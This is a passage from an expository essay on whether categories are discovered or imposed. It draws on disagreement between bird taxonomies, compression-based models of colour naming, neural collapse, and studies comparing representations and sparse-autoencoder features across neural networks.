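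Conix, Cuypers and Pence (2024), in *Measuring and explaining disagreement in bird taxonomy*, extended the comparison to all living birds. They found 12,730 groups that at least one of four lists treated as a species, and the lists agreed fully on only 62% of them. For 8%, the lists disagreed about the name, usually about which genus the birds belonged to. For 12%, lists recognised the same group but disagreed about whether it was a species or a subspecies. For 20%, at least one list recognised a group that another did not recognise at all, which Conix and colleagues call a concept conflict.

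Two lists can have a concept conflict without disagreeing about where a boundary runs. If one list treats two groups of birds as subspecies of a single species and another treats them as separate species, the second list has no group that combines them. The combined group then counts as a concept conflict, even though the lists differ only in how finely they divide the birds. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on the share of groups whose boundaries cut across those on another list.

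Barn owls show both kinds of disagreement. The table, based on Conix and colleagues' description, shows how each list assigned their populations to species.

| Population | BirdLife | Clements | Howard and Moore | IOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Africa | *alba* | *alba* | *alba* | *alba* |
| Mainland Americas | *alba* | *alba* | *alba* | *furcata* |
| Australia | *alba* | *alba* | *delicatula* | *javanica* |
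| Other eastern populations | *alba* | *alba* | *alba* | *javanica* |
| Andaman Islands | *alba* | *deroepstorffi* | *deroepstorffi* | *deroepstorffi* |
| Two Caribbean forms | *glaucops* | *alba* | *alba* | *furcata* |

Every IOC species fits inside a Clements species, so the two lists differ only in how finely they divide the owls. BirdLife and Clements disagree about which owls belong to *alba*. BirdLife includes the Andaman owls and excludes the two Caribbean forms, while Clements does the reverse. Of the six possible pairs of lists, two differ only in how finely they divide the owls, and the other four have species that overlap without either containing the other.

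These versions of the barn owl look like near-copies of one concept. An ornithologist who uses BirdLife's list and one who uses Clements's would agree about every barn owl in Europe, Africa, Australia and the mainland Americas, and might not notice that their concepts differed. Two concepts can also be near-copies when one list splits the owls more finely than the other. For example, Howard and Moore's *alba* is the same as Clements's except that it leaves out the Australian birds.

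Barn owls are an unusually controversial case, so Conix and colleagues also examined ten concept conflicts chosen at random. Typically, ornithologists broadly agreed about the basic populations but grouped them into species and subspecies differently. If this is true in general, the alternatives do not form a continuum, because rival versions of a species differ by whole populations. There can still be many alternatives, since four populations can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975. Most of these groupings would make no biological sense, but two people could agree completely about the populations and still have slightly different concepts of the species.

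Differences in species concept do not explain the disagreement between the lists well, though pluralists might expect them to explain most of it. BirdLife and the Howard and Moore list both use the biological species concept, yet they differed the most, on about 24% of the groups. The IOC and Clements lists use different species concepts and differed the least, on about 7.5%. Some of the disagreement reflects old information, since nobody had updated the Howard and Moore list since 2014. But when Conix and colleagues left that list out, the other three still differed on 22% of the groups.

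If the lists disagreed only because ornithologists lacked data, the lists should agree more about well-studied birds. Conix and colleagues used the numbers of web pages, scientific papers and recorded sightings to estimate how well studied each species was. The lists disagreed less about the rank of well-studied birds, but concept conflicts were just as common for these birds, or slightly more so. Conix and colleagues tentatively suggest that a few specimens may look clearly distinct, while a larger collection reveals subtler variation and conflicting evidence.

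More data has sometimes led zoologists to agree on coarser categories. Mallet and colleagues describe how, as museum collections grew around 1900, zoologists found that many apparently distinct species from different areas graded into one another where they met. Zoologists began to treat each such group as subspecies of one widespread species.

### Agreement by vote

Most of the organisations behind these lists have since agreed on a unified checklist, AviList, though the Howard and Moore team chose not to take part. Discussions began in 2016, and a committee worked on the list from February 2020 to July 2024. It compared three world lists and two regional ones, discussed each discrepancy in how they defined species, genera and families, and resolved it by open majority vote. For example, the committee had to decide whether the Mexican duck is a separate species from the mallard.

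The first version of *AviList* came out in June 2025 and recognises 11,131 species. The project resolved more than 1,000 conflicts over species (Rheindt, Donald, Donsker et al., 2025). The IOC and Clements lists are no longer revised independently, and BirdLife is gradually adopting the same classification, so future agreement between these lists will be very weak evidence of whether ornithologists would converge on their own.

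Some of the committee's decisions only changed how finely it divided the birds. For example, it split the island thrush into 16 species. But it redrew the boundaries of the red-rumped swallow. Before that, the European, African and Asian populations could all count as one species, with the striated swallow of Asia as another. The committee made the European and African birds two separate species and merged the Asian red-rumped swallows with the striated swallow. The old red-rumped swallow and the new Asian species share some populations, but each also includes birds that the other leaves out.

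The change makes little difference to someone who watches these swallows only in Spain, because the birds there all belonged to one species before and still do. Likewise, it would make little difference to a villager in the Arfak Mountains if ornithologists redrew a local species to include birds from another island. Within one area, people differ mostly in how finely they divide organisms, except in a few groups such as the Australian raptors. The clearest disagreements over boundaries, such as those about barn owls and swallows, arise when experts decide which distant populations belong together. These disagreements still count against the strict claim that near-copies never occur, at least for species that range over several continents.

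## How a learner can put categories into continuous data

Villagers and zoologists agree on how to classify local birds, probably because there are gaps between the kinds. But separate categories in a learner do not prove that there are gaps in what it has observed, because a learner that cannot store everything may have to divide continuous data into groups.

### Why limited memory leads to categories

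Suppose a learner sees grey paint chips whose shades are spread evenly from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It needs no categories if it can store an exact number for each chip. But if it can store only one of a few labels, it must later guess each chip's shade from the label, and its guesses will be slightly wrong. This is lossy compression, which saves memory by accepting some error and is usually used for digital photographs and music files.

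A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the guess and the truth. With only one label, the best guess is always 0.5, and the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two labels, "dark" and "light", the learner also has to choose a cut *t* between them. The best guess for a dark chip is the average dark shade, *t*/2, and the best guess for a light one is (1 + *t*)/2. The error is then

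*E*(*t*) = [*t*³ + (1 − *t*)³] / 12

This is smallest at *t* = 1/2, where it is 1/48, or about 0.021. The best two-category code therefore cuts at the midpoint, although a chip at 0.49 looks much more like one at 0.51 than like one at 0.1.

The cut moves if the data change slightly. Suppose light chips become a little more common, so that the density of chips rises steadily from 0.8 at black to 1.2 at white. The best cut is then about 0.517. The cut also moves if the learner measures error on another scale. People tend to notice small differences between dark greys more easily than between light ones, and we can imitate this by measuring squared error on a power of the shade. As the power falls from 0.9 to 0.5 (the square root), the best cut moves continuously from 0.48 to 0.38.

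The boundary between categories can move by any amount, even though the number of categories can only change by a whole number. This weakens the clustering argument for the discreteness claim. Each learner here has a single best way to divide the chips in two, but the best divisions for different learners form a continuum, as with the colour palettes discussed earlier. The learners therefore hold near-copies of the concept "dark".

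### Categories that split at a threshold

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, describes a method in which categories appear one after another as capacity grows. Each category has a centre, and an item at *x* belongs to the category with centre *c* with a probability proportional to

exp(−(*x* − *c*)² / *T*)

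*T* is called the temperature, by analogy with a metal that cools slowly. At a high temperature, each item belongs almost equally to every category, and near zero it belongs entirely to the nearest one. The algorithm alternates between assigning items and moving centres, like the clustering algorithms described earlier, but weights each item by its probability of belonging to each category. Once the centres settle, it lowers the temperature a little and repeats. At a lower temperature, the learner can store more information for the same reduction in error, so cooling amounts to increasing its capacity.

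At first, all the centres sit together at the average of the data, which makes them a single category. To see when it splits, move two centres a tiny distance *δ* to either side. An item at a distance *u* above the average now belongs to the upper centre with a probability of about 1/2 + *uδ*/*T*. When the algorithm recalculates the upper centre from these probabilities, its new distance from the average is

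*δ*′ = (2*σ*² / *T*) × *δ*

where *σ*² is the variance of the data. If *T* is more than twice the variance, the distance shrinks with every round and the centres merge again. If *T* is less than that, the distance grows and one category becomes two. When items vary in several ways at once, the split is along the direction of greatest variation, and only the variance in that direction counts. The new categories later split by the same rule.

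The variance of the grey chips is 1/12, so the threshold is a temperature of 1/6, or about 0.167. The learner has one category at 0.17 and two at 0.16, centred on 0.43 and 0.57, although the chips are the same. If the learner is limited to two categories, the centres move gradually apart as the temperature falls further, until they reach 0.25 and 0.75. At any temperature above zero, membership is a matter of degree, so categories can be countable without having sharp edges.

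Rose also gives an example in which the data do contain clusters, with points drawn from six bell-shaped distributions. As the temperature falls, the number of categories rises in steps from one to six. When the temperature reaches a value that corresponds to the spread of a single cluster, the categories break up into many at once (19 in one plot), because a round cluster has no preferred direction in which to split.

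With squared error, the best code for a learner of limited capacity almost always uses a discrete set of representative values, even if the data have no gaps. The main exception is data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, for which the best code can use a continuous range. Rose notes that researchers had assumed continuous codes were typical because they had exact solutions only for such exceptions.

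A shortage of data can have a similar effect. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly et al., 2018) considers which hypotheses a learner should start with, and how much weight to give each, to learn as much as possible from a limited number of observations. The best set is often discrete even when the unknown quantity is continuous. For example, if a learner will see one flip of a coin that could have any bias, the best set has just two hypotheses, that the coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. For two flips, the set also includes a fair coin, with a weight of about 12%. The set grows as the number of flips increases, and with unlimited data the weight spreads over every possible bias.

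### How languages divide colours

The colours people can see have no gaps like the one between blackbirds and starlings, and languages divide them differently. Russian, for instance, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. The World Color Survey asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name the same 330 colour chips.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used these data, along with data from American English, to test whether colour words are an efficient form of compression. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, with some perceptual uncertainty, and a listener tries to recover it from a word. The complexity of a language is how much information its words carry about what the speaker has in mind. Its accuracy is how much they tell the listener about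 the colour. An efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

complexity − *β* × accuracy

The number *β* determines how much complexity an extra bit of accuracy is worth. When *β* is 1 or less, no set of words does better than a single word for all colours. As *β* increases, the categories in the best set of words split in a series of sudden changes, much as they do in deterministic annealing.

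All the languages came close to the theoretical limit. For languages not used to fit the model, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier approach that measured complexity by the number of colour terms. The model's categories also resembled real ones, with an average difference of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the earlier approach. Zaslavsky and colleagues varied only *β* between languages, so differences in how finely people need to distinguish colours could explain much of the variety among colour vocabularies.

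Efficiency alone does not determine where the boundaries fall, because many other systems are just as efficient. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial colour-naming systems with three to ten categories each. They placed the categories' centres at random and gave each colour a high chance of taking the name of a nearby centre. All 800 systems were close to the limit of efficiency, and they tended to be closer than the real languages. About 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey.

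Carlsson and colleagues then had each pair in a series of small neural networks learn colour names from the previous pair and use them in a guessing game. The resulting naming systems were at least as efficient as the random ones and more like those of human languages. They were no more complex than human systems, even when the networks could use 100 words. Perhaps the need to learn and use a vocabulary rules out many efficient but unusual systems.

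Using words may itself impose categories. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, also trained networks to identify colours for each other. The networks developed efficient naming systems, similar in complexity to human ones, but this depended crucially on having to use discrete symbols. A speaker who could show the exact colour would have less need for colour categories.

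A good fit to this theory cannot show whether a learner found its categories or imposed them, because efficient compression helps explain names both for animals, which usually fall into separate groups in any one place, and for colours, which do not. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the same trade-off predicts names for containers and animals, as well as pronoun systems. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) finds that a series of increasingly detailed efficient systems reproduces aspects of how languages add names for animals.

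### Colour categories in language models

In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 language models to name the survey's 330 chips in English. Many did surprisingly badly, given how much English text they had learned from. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally did better, and Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers. But even the best models struggled when given colour coordinates that better reflect human perception instead of the usual red, green and blue values. The models' success may therefore depend partly on how internet text usually describes colours.

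To reduce the influence of familiar colour words, Imel and Zaslavsky gave four of the models made-up words assigned to colours at random. They did not tell the models that the input numbers represented colours. Each model learned from a few examples and labelled all the chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Within about four rounds, the random systems had become nearly efficient. Gemini 2.0 produced systems with the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three settled on simpler ones.

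Shifting the final boundaries around the circle of hues made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less like human languages. The results for the other models were less clear. Some boundary positions can therefore be better than others even without gaps in the data, because colours are not evenly arranged in the space that represents how people see them.

A single model can also use different boundaries in different languages. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports that GPT-4 appeared to separate lighter and darker blues when naming colours in Russian, as Russian speakers do, but not in English. It would be hard to say which language's colour terms match the model's "real" concept of blue. The model may instead represent shades more finely than either vocabulary does.

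Other evidence suggests that language models discard more detail than people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* compared more than 40 models with people on classic tests of categorisation. The models broadly matched human category boundaries but missed finer distinctions in meaning. So two learners can agree on which items belong to a category but differ in how they represent the variation within it.

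### Neural collapse

Training on labels can create separate categories more directly. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when a large network that sorts pictures into classes continues training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures. In the network's last layer, just before the label output, different pictures of the same class come to produce almost identical activity. Each class shrinks towards a point, and the points spread out until they are all equally far apart.

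With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. For *C* classes, the angle between any two points, measured from the centre, has a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. In a fully collapsed network trained on cats, dogs, trucks and seven other classes, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks, because the final arrangement reflects the number of labels and not how similar the labelled things are.

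Suppose someone labels grey chips "dark" below a lightness of 0.3 and "light" above it, then trains a network until its last layer maps all the training chips with the same label to a single point. Chips at 0.29 and 0.31 would end up at opposite points, while chips at 0.31 and 1 would share one. If the boundary had been 0.4, the network would have learned the same two points, but the chips between 0.3 and 0.4 would have moved to the "dark" one. In either case, a researcher who looked only at the last layer would see two separate categories, even though the chips form a continuum.

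Collapse does not always occur, though. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it depends on the network's size relative to its training data, which measure of error the network minimises and how training proceeds. Collapse is also a matter of degree, since according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) it starts before a network has fitted all its training data and then increases gradually.

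A network that has collapsed on its training pictures may not collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for a standard network trained on a standard set of small pictures. In several settings, networks that had collapsed further on their training data did worse on new pictures or new tasks. One plausible reason is that collapse discards differences within a class. A network trained only to recognise "bird" might lose the differences between blackbirds and starlings, which it would need to tell them apart later.

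These results are mainly about networks trained on a fixed list of labels. The features researchers find inside language models may have other causes.

### Testing whether a category is imposed

One way to tell imposed categories from discovered ones is to change the learner's capacity, its objective or the sample it sees, and check whether the cut moves. For example, the table gives the best cuts for the grey chips with and without those between 0.4 and 0.6.

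| Conditions | Chips evenly spread | Gap from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Light chips slightly more common | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Error measured on the square root of the shade | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Three categories | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.20 and 0.55, or 0.45 and 0.80 |

The cut moves in both sets of chips, but where there is a gap, one cut always falls inside it, so no chip switches sides. Without a gap, moving the cut from 0.50 to 0.38 changes the label of 12% of the chips.

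The last row helps explain why villagers' and zoologists' categories for local birds usually differ only in how finely they divide the birds. When there is a gap, the third category comes from splitting "dark" or "light", so the finer categories fit inside the coarser ones, whereas without a gap the new middle category takes chips from both. A single comparison can mislead, however, because four categories for the evenly spread chips would again include a cut at 0.50 and so would fit inside the original two.

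Colour categories do not do very well on this test. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four versions of a model that processed pictures the same way but had language components of different sizes. "Brown" made up 10% of the answers from the smallest version and 3% from one of the larger ones. These versions differed in capacity, but they may also have differed in other ways.

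The sample also matters, including how often people need to talk about each thing. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) controlled this in simple artificial worlds. A category is convex if anything between two of its members is also a member. When speakers needed all meanings equally often, efficient categories were almost perfectly convex. In another world, two meanings at opposite ends of a line referred to the same things and together accounted for 91% of use. Efficient categories were hardly convex in that world, presumably because one word covered both ends and left out the middle. So changing what people need to talk about can change the shape of the best categories as well as their boundaries.

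The test can go wrong in two ways. As with bird names, learners may agree on a cut only because they have the same senses. Most people have the same three types of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes, so even complete agreement about colours would not show that the boundaries exist outside human vision. A learner may also miss real gaps because it has too little capacity. If the data has six clumps and the learner can form only five categories, it will probably merge two clumps, and small changes in the data could determine which two. Researchers therefore need to test learners with a range of capacities and, ideally, different senses.

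A cut can fail the test even when the quantity it divides passes. Learners who divide the grey chips at 0.38, 0.48 and 0.50 have different concepts of "dark", but with more capacity each would track the shade more precisely, and their measurements would carry the same information. The hybrid index in a hybrid swarm is another such quantity.

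## Whether trained networks share separate concepts

It is hard to tell from people's words alone whether they found a category or imposed it. Trained networks are easier to examine because researchers can record all of their internal activity. A network turns each picture or piece of text into long lists of numbers, which are its representation of that input. Researchers can compare these representations to see whether networks trained separately learned the same concepts.

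### Agreement between models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They compared vision models' representations of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with language models' representations of the captions, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely.

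The lists of numbers differ in length and meaning between networks, so researchers compare the relations between items instead. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry of two representations. Another measures the fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks share. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a dog have captions among the ten nearest to the dog picture's caption, the score for that item is 0.3.

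*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can score high on similarity of overall geometry by chance. If each network produces *d* numbers per item and researchers compare *n* items, the score for two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026), Brbić recalls that the team began by asking why two random, untrained networks should score as similar at all.

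To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

*s*′ = max[(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0]

A score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 with a threshold of 0.30, but 0.37 with a threshold of 0.05. Where the reported score was the best match between layers, each shuffle also used the best match.

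They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models matched more closely on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

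Even this may be too strong. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items. If the collection contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will both group them because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

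When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision models and those in language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference.

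This roughly fits the clustering argument that learners find the same groups when large gaps separate them. But it is weak evidence about concepts as specific as a species. Two networks could both distinguish warblers from ducks but differ in which warblers they represent as most similar.

### What similarity scores leave out

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible kinds of agreement between networks from weaker to stronger. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks have the strongest kind of agreement, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is close to the weakest kind.

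Even a perfect score would not show that two networks have the same separate concepts. Suppose one network represents a gear's temperature *T* along one direction and its speed *ω* along another, while a second network represents only the blends *T* + *ω* and *T* − *ω*. In suitable units, the second representation is an enlarged, rotated mirror image of the first. CKA ignores such changes, and every item keeps the same neighbours, so the two networks would match perfectly on both measures even though only the first has a separate direction for temperature.

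Neighbour overlap can also be perfect when the items have no gaps between them. Two networks that arrange grey paint chips by shade will give every chip the same neighbours, even if they divide dark from light at different points or not at all.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose two networks both represent a car's make and the angle of the photograph, but the first gives more weight to the angle. For a given photograph, the first network's nearest neighbour may be a different make seen from the same angle, while the second network's may be the same make seen from another angle. The networks could then have no neighbours in common even though they have exactly the same concepts.

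Theoretical guarantees have a similar limit. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* treats a network's model of the world as a system with hidden states that takes in actions and predicts observations. In general, two such systems can make the same predictions without having similar hidden states. But if the systems are linear and as small as possible, and their predictions are close enough, both can be translated into a common system, with an error that grows only in proportion to the difference in predictions. This is encouraging, because tiny differences in predictions can undermine the guarantee for natural latents. However, the smallest linear system is unique only up to a change of coordinates, which can turn temperature and speed into blends of the two.

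### Taking a network apart

To find individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity as a sum of features. If *x* is the list of numbers that the first network produces at some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction *d*, which is also a list of numbers, and a strength *f*(*x*), which depends on the input and is usually zero. The constant *b* is the same for every input. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training either penalises the autoencoder for using many at once or lets it use only a fixed number at once, such as 64. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it stands for.

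Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features were canonical, meaning that the list was unique and complete and its features could not be broken down further. They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2, an early language model, and also studied two existing autoencoders for a newer model.

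One difficulty, feature splitting, was already known. A small autoencoder might have one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one has separate features for the letters, the digits and the encoded text. This alone counts against the discreteness claim no more than people having several finer concepts of snow does.

Another difficulty, called absorption, can arise when an autoencoder has one feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature sometimes fails to activate on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. The general feature then picks out words beginning with L except "lion", which few people would consider a natural category.

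Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders also had entirely new features. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the autoencoder with 768 features resembled it. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its description of GPT-2's activity, so its set of features had been incomplete.

Large autoencoders also learned some features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every combination, but two must be active to represent a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active at a time. An autoencoder that has room for nine features and must keep few active will therefore tend to learn "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square".

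Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so it leaves out much of what the features represent. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

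### Runs that differ only in their starting point

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so researchers can retrain it with different ones and see whether they get the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two runs as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect the feature and those that describe it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

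Only 42% of the features matched for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had a clear meaning, so they were not just noise.

These results are evidence against a unique list of features, but they do not show a continuum of near-copies. Most features either had a close counterpart in the other run or had nothing much like them. If every run had found slightly different versions of the same features, we would expect many pairs to be moderately similar.

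In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a much larger test. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

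Removing the stable features made the autoencoder much worse at reconstructing GPT-2's activity, while removing four times as many unstable ones made little difference. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to details such as punctuation or word fragments.

However, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the space of possible activity. Each run seems to have divided that region along different directions, as one person might describe a gear by its temperature and speed and another by two blends of the two. When Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with known features in such a region, the autoencoders found the region but not the individual features. So the problem with blends occurs in practice, though in GPT-2 it mainly affects features that matter little.

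The threshold for a match is also rather loose. If the directions for temperature and speed are perpendicular, a direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with each, so a feature for temperature would match a feature for an equal blend of the two. The division into high and low groups suggests that most matches are closer than this, but testing for near-copies would require examining how similarity varies among the matched features.

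### Whether the tool is at fault

A network could have definite concepts that an autoencoder fails to find. Some results depend heavily on the kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with an older design that penalises activity than with one that allows a fixed number of active features. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to make features more consistent, reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features even with the fixed-number design, after suitable design choices. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders by collecting features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these autoencoders described GPT-2's activity nearly as well as before.

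Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most detailed reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's representations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a long list, and ask what an autoencoder should then find. Under their conditions, any shorter list that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second new word, "nosidewalk". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the person can describe the same scenes using no more words in total, and needs only one for a lone tree.

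This argument gives a reason for separate concepts that does not depend on gaps between items. But it works only if the features sometimes occur apart, as when trees appear without sidewalks, which is common. Every gear has both a temperature and a speed. If a network had to represent both for every gear, neither would ever be absent, and the argument would not rule out blends. It therefore supports discreteness better for features that are sometimes absent than for quantities that are always present.

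Peng and colleagues also predict that a small autoencoder will find the most common atomic features, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

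The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return in a larger autoencoder. The table shows how often the best feature for text beginning with "a" was active on text with four beginnings more specific than "a".

| Features in the autoencoder | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

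The middle autoencoder had separate features, each combining "a" with one of the longer beginnings. The largest had one feature for "a" and others for the longer beginnings, and it used them together. The temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed smaller autoencoders to use as many features at once as the largest ones. At least some splitting therefore comes from the limits researchers place on autoencoders. The grey-chip learner's categories likewise changed with its capacity, even though the chips stayed the same.

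A general feature and a specific one can still have more than one correct description. Suppose the feature for pets has direction *p* and strength *z*ₚ, and the feature for dogs has direction *q* and strength *z*_q. For any number *λ* of zero or more,

*z*ₚ*p* + *z*_q*q* = (*z*ₚ + *λz*_q)*p* + *z*_q(*q* − *λp*)

The dog direction can therefore shift any amount away from the pet direction without affecting the total, as long as the strength of the pet feature changes to compensate. All these versions of "dog" are active on exactly the same texts, so they are arguably one concept, even though their directions form a continuum.

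Agreement between models was much lower than agreement between autoencoders of different sizes. Of the 131,072 features for each model, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. If autoencoders miss many rare features, as the theory implies, these figures understate what the models share. But they fall far short of showing that the two models have the same list of concepts, and both models learned from text that people wrote.

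### Curved representations

Networks represent some quantities, which have no obvious division into a list of features. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict from the text alone where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, compares it with the usual line width and checks whether the next word will fit.

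Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Replacing the activity for one count with the activity for another changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line, which shows that the model uses this curve.

A tool similar to a sparse autoencoder divided the same curve into ten features. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. At most character counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths gave a good estimate of the position between them. Saying that the model has one continuous quantity for line position is at least as accurate as saying that it has ten concepts, though someone who saw only the list of features might conclude that it has ten.

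*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports comparable curves in other models. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year formed another. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of over 0.99.

Modell and colleagues propose that a representation has the same basic shape as what it represents. A feature that is either present or absent corresponds to a single point, a set of separate values to a set of separate points, and a continuous quantity to a curve or loop. If they are right, researchers can look for gaps in a representation without first deciding how to divide it. But training on labels can create gaps, as in neural collapse, so a gap in the representation would not prove that there is one in the world.

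Curves could explain some of the disagreement between runs. If colours are spread fairly evenly around a loop, an autoencoder that covers the loop with a few features could place those features at slightly different positions in each run. The runs would then produce near-copies of each other's features, just as dividing points around a circle into three groups can give slightly different groups each time. This doesn't always happen, though. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features for line position were similar in dictionaries of different sizes. Perhaps uneven spacing or bends in the curve make some positions better than others.

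Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with atomic features. A group of features that tend to be active together can trace a curve, and small groups of features in their autoencoders reproduced the curves for dates and colours. So finding either one does not rule out the other. Choosing between the two descriptions would require knowing which one the network's later calculations depend on, or which stays the same when researchers retrain the network.

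### Species inside networks

Peng and colleagues also looked for species among their autoencoders' features, using a classification from GBIF, an international database of organisms. On average, autoencoders of the two largest sizes had the features that best matched the groups at each level of the classification. The Google and Nvidia models shared a feature that responded to species of milkvetch, a group of plants in the pea family. But these models were trained on human writing about species, so they may have learned the classification along with facts about the organisms.

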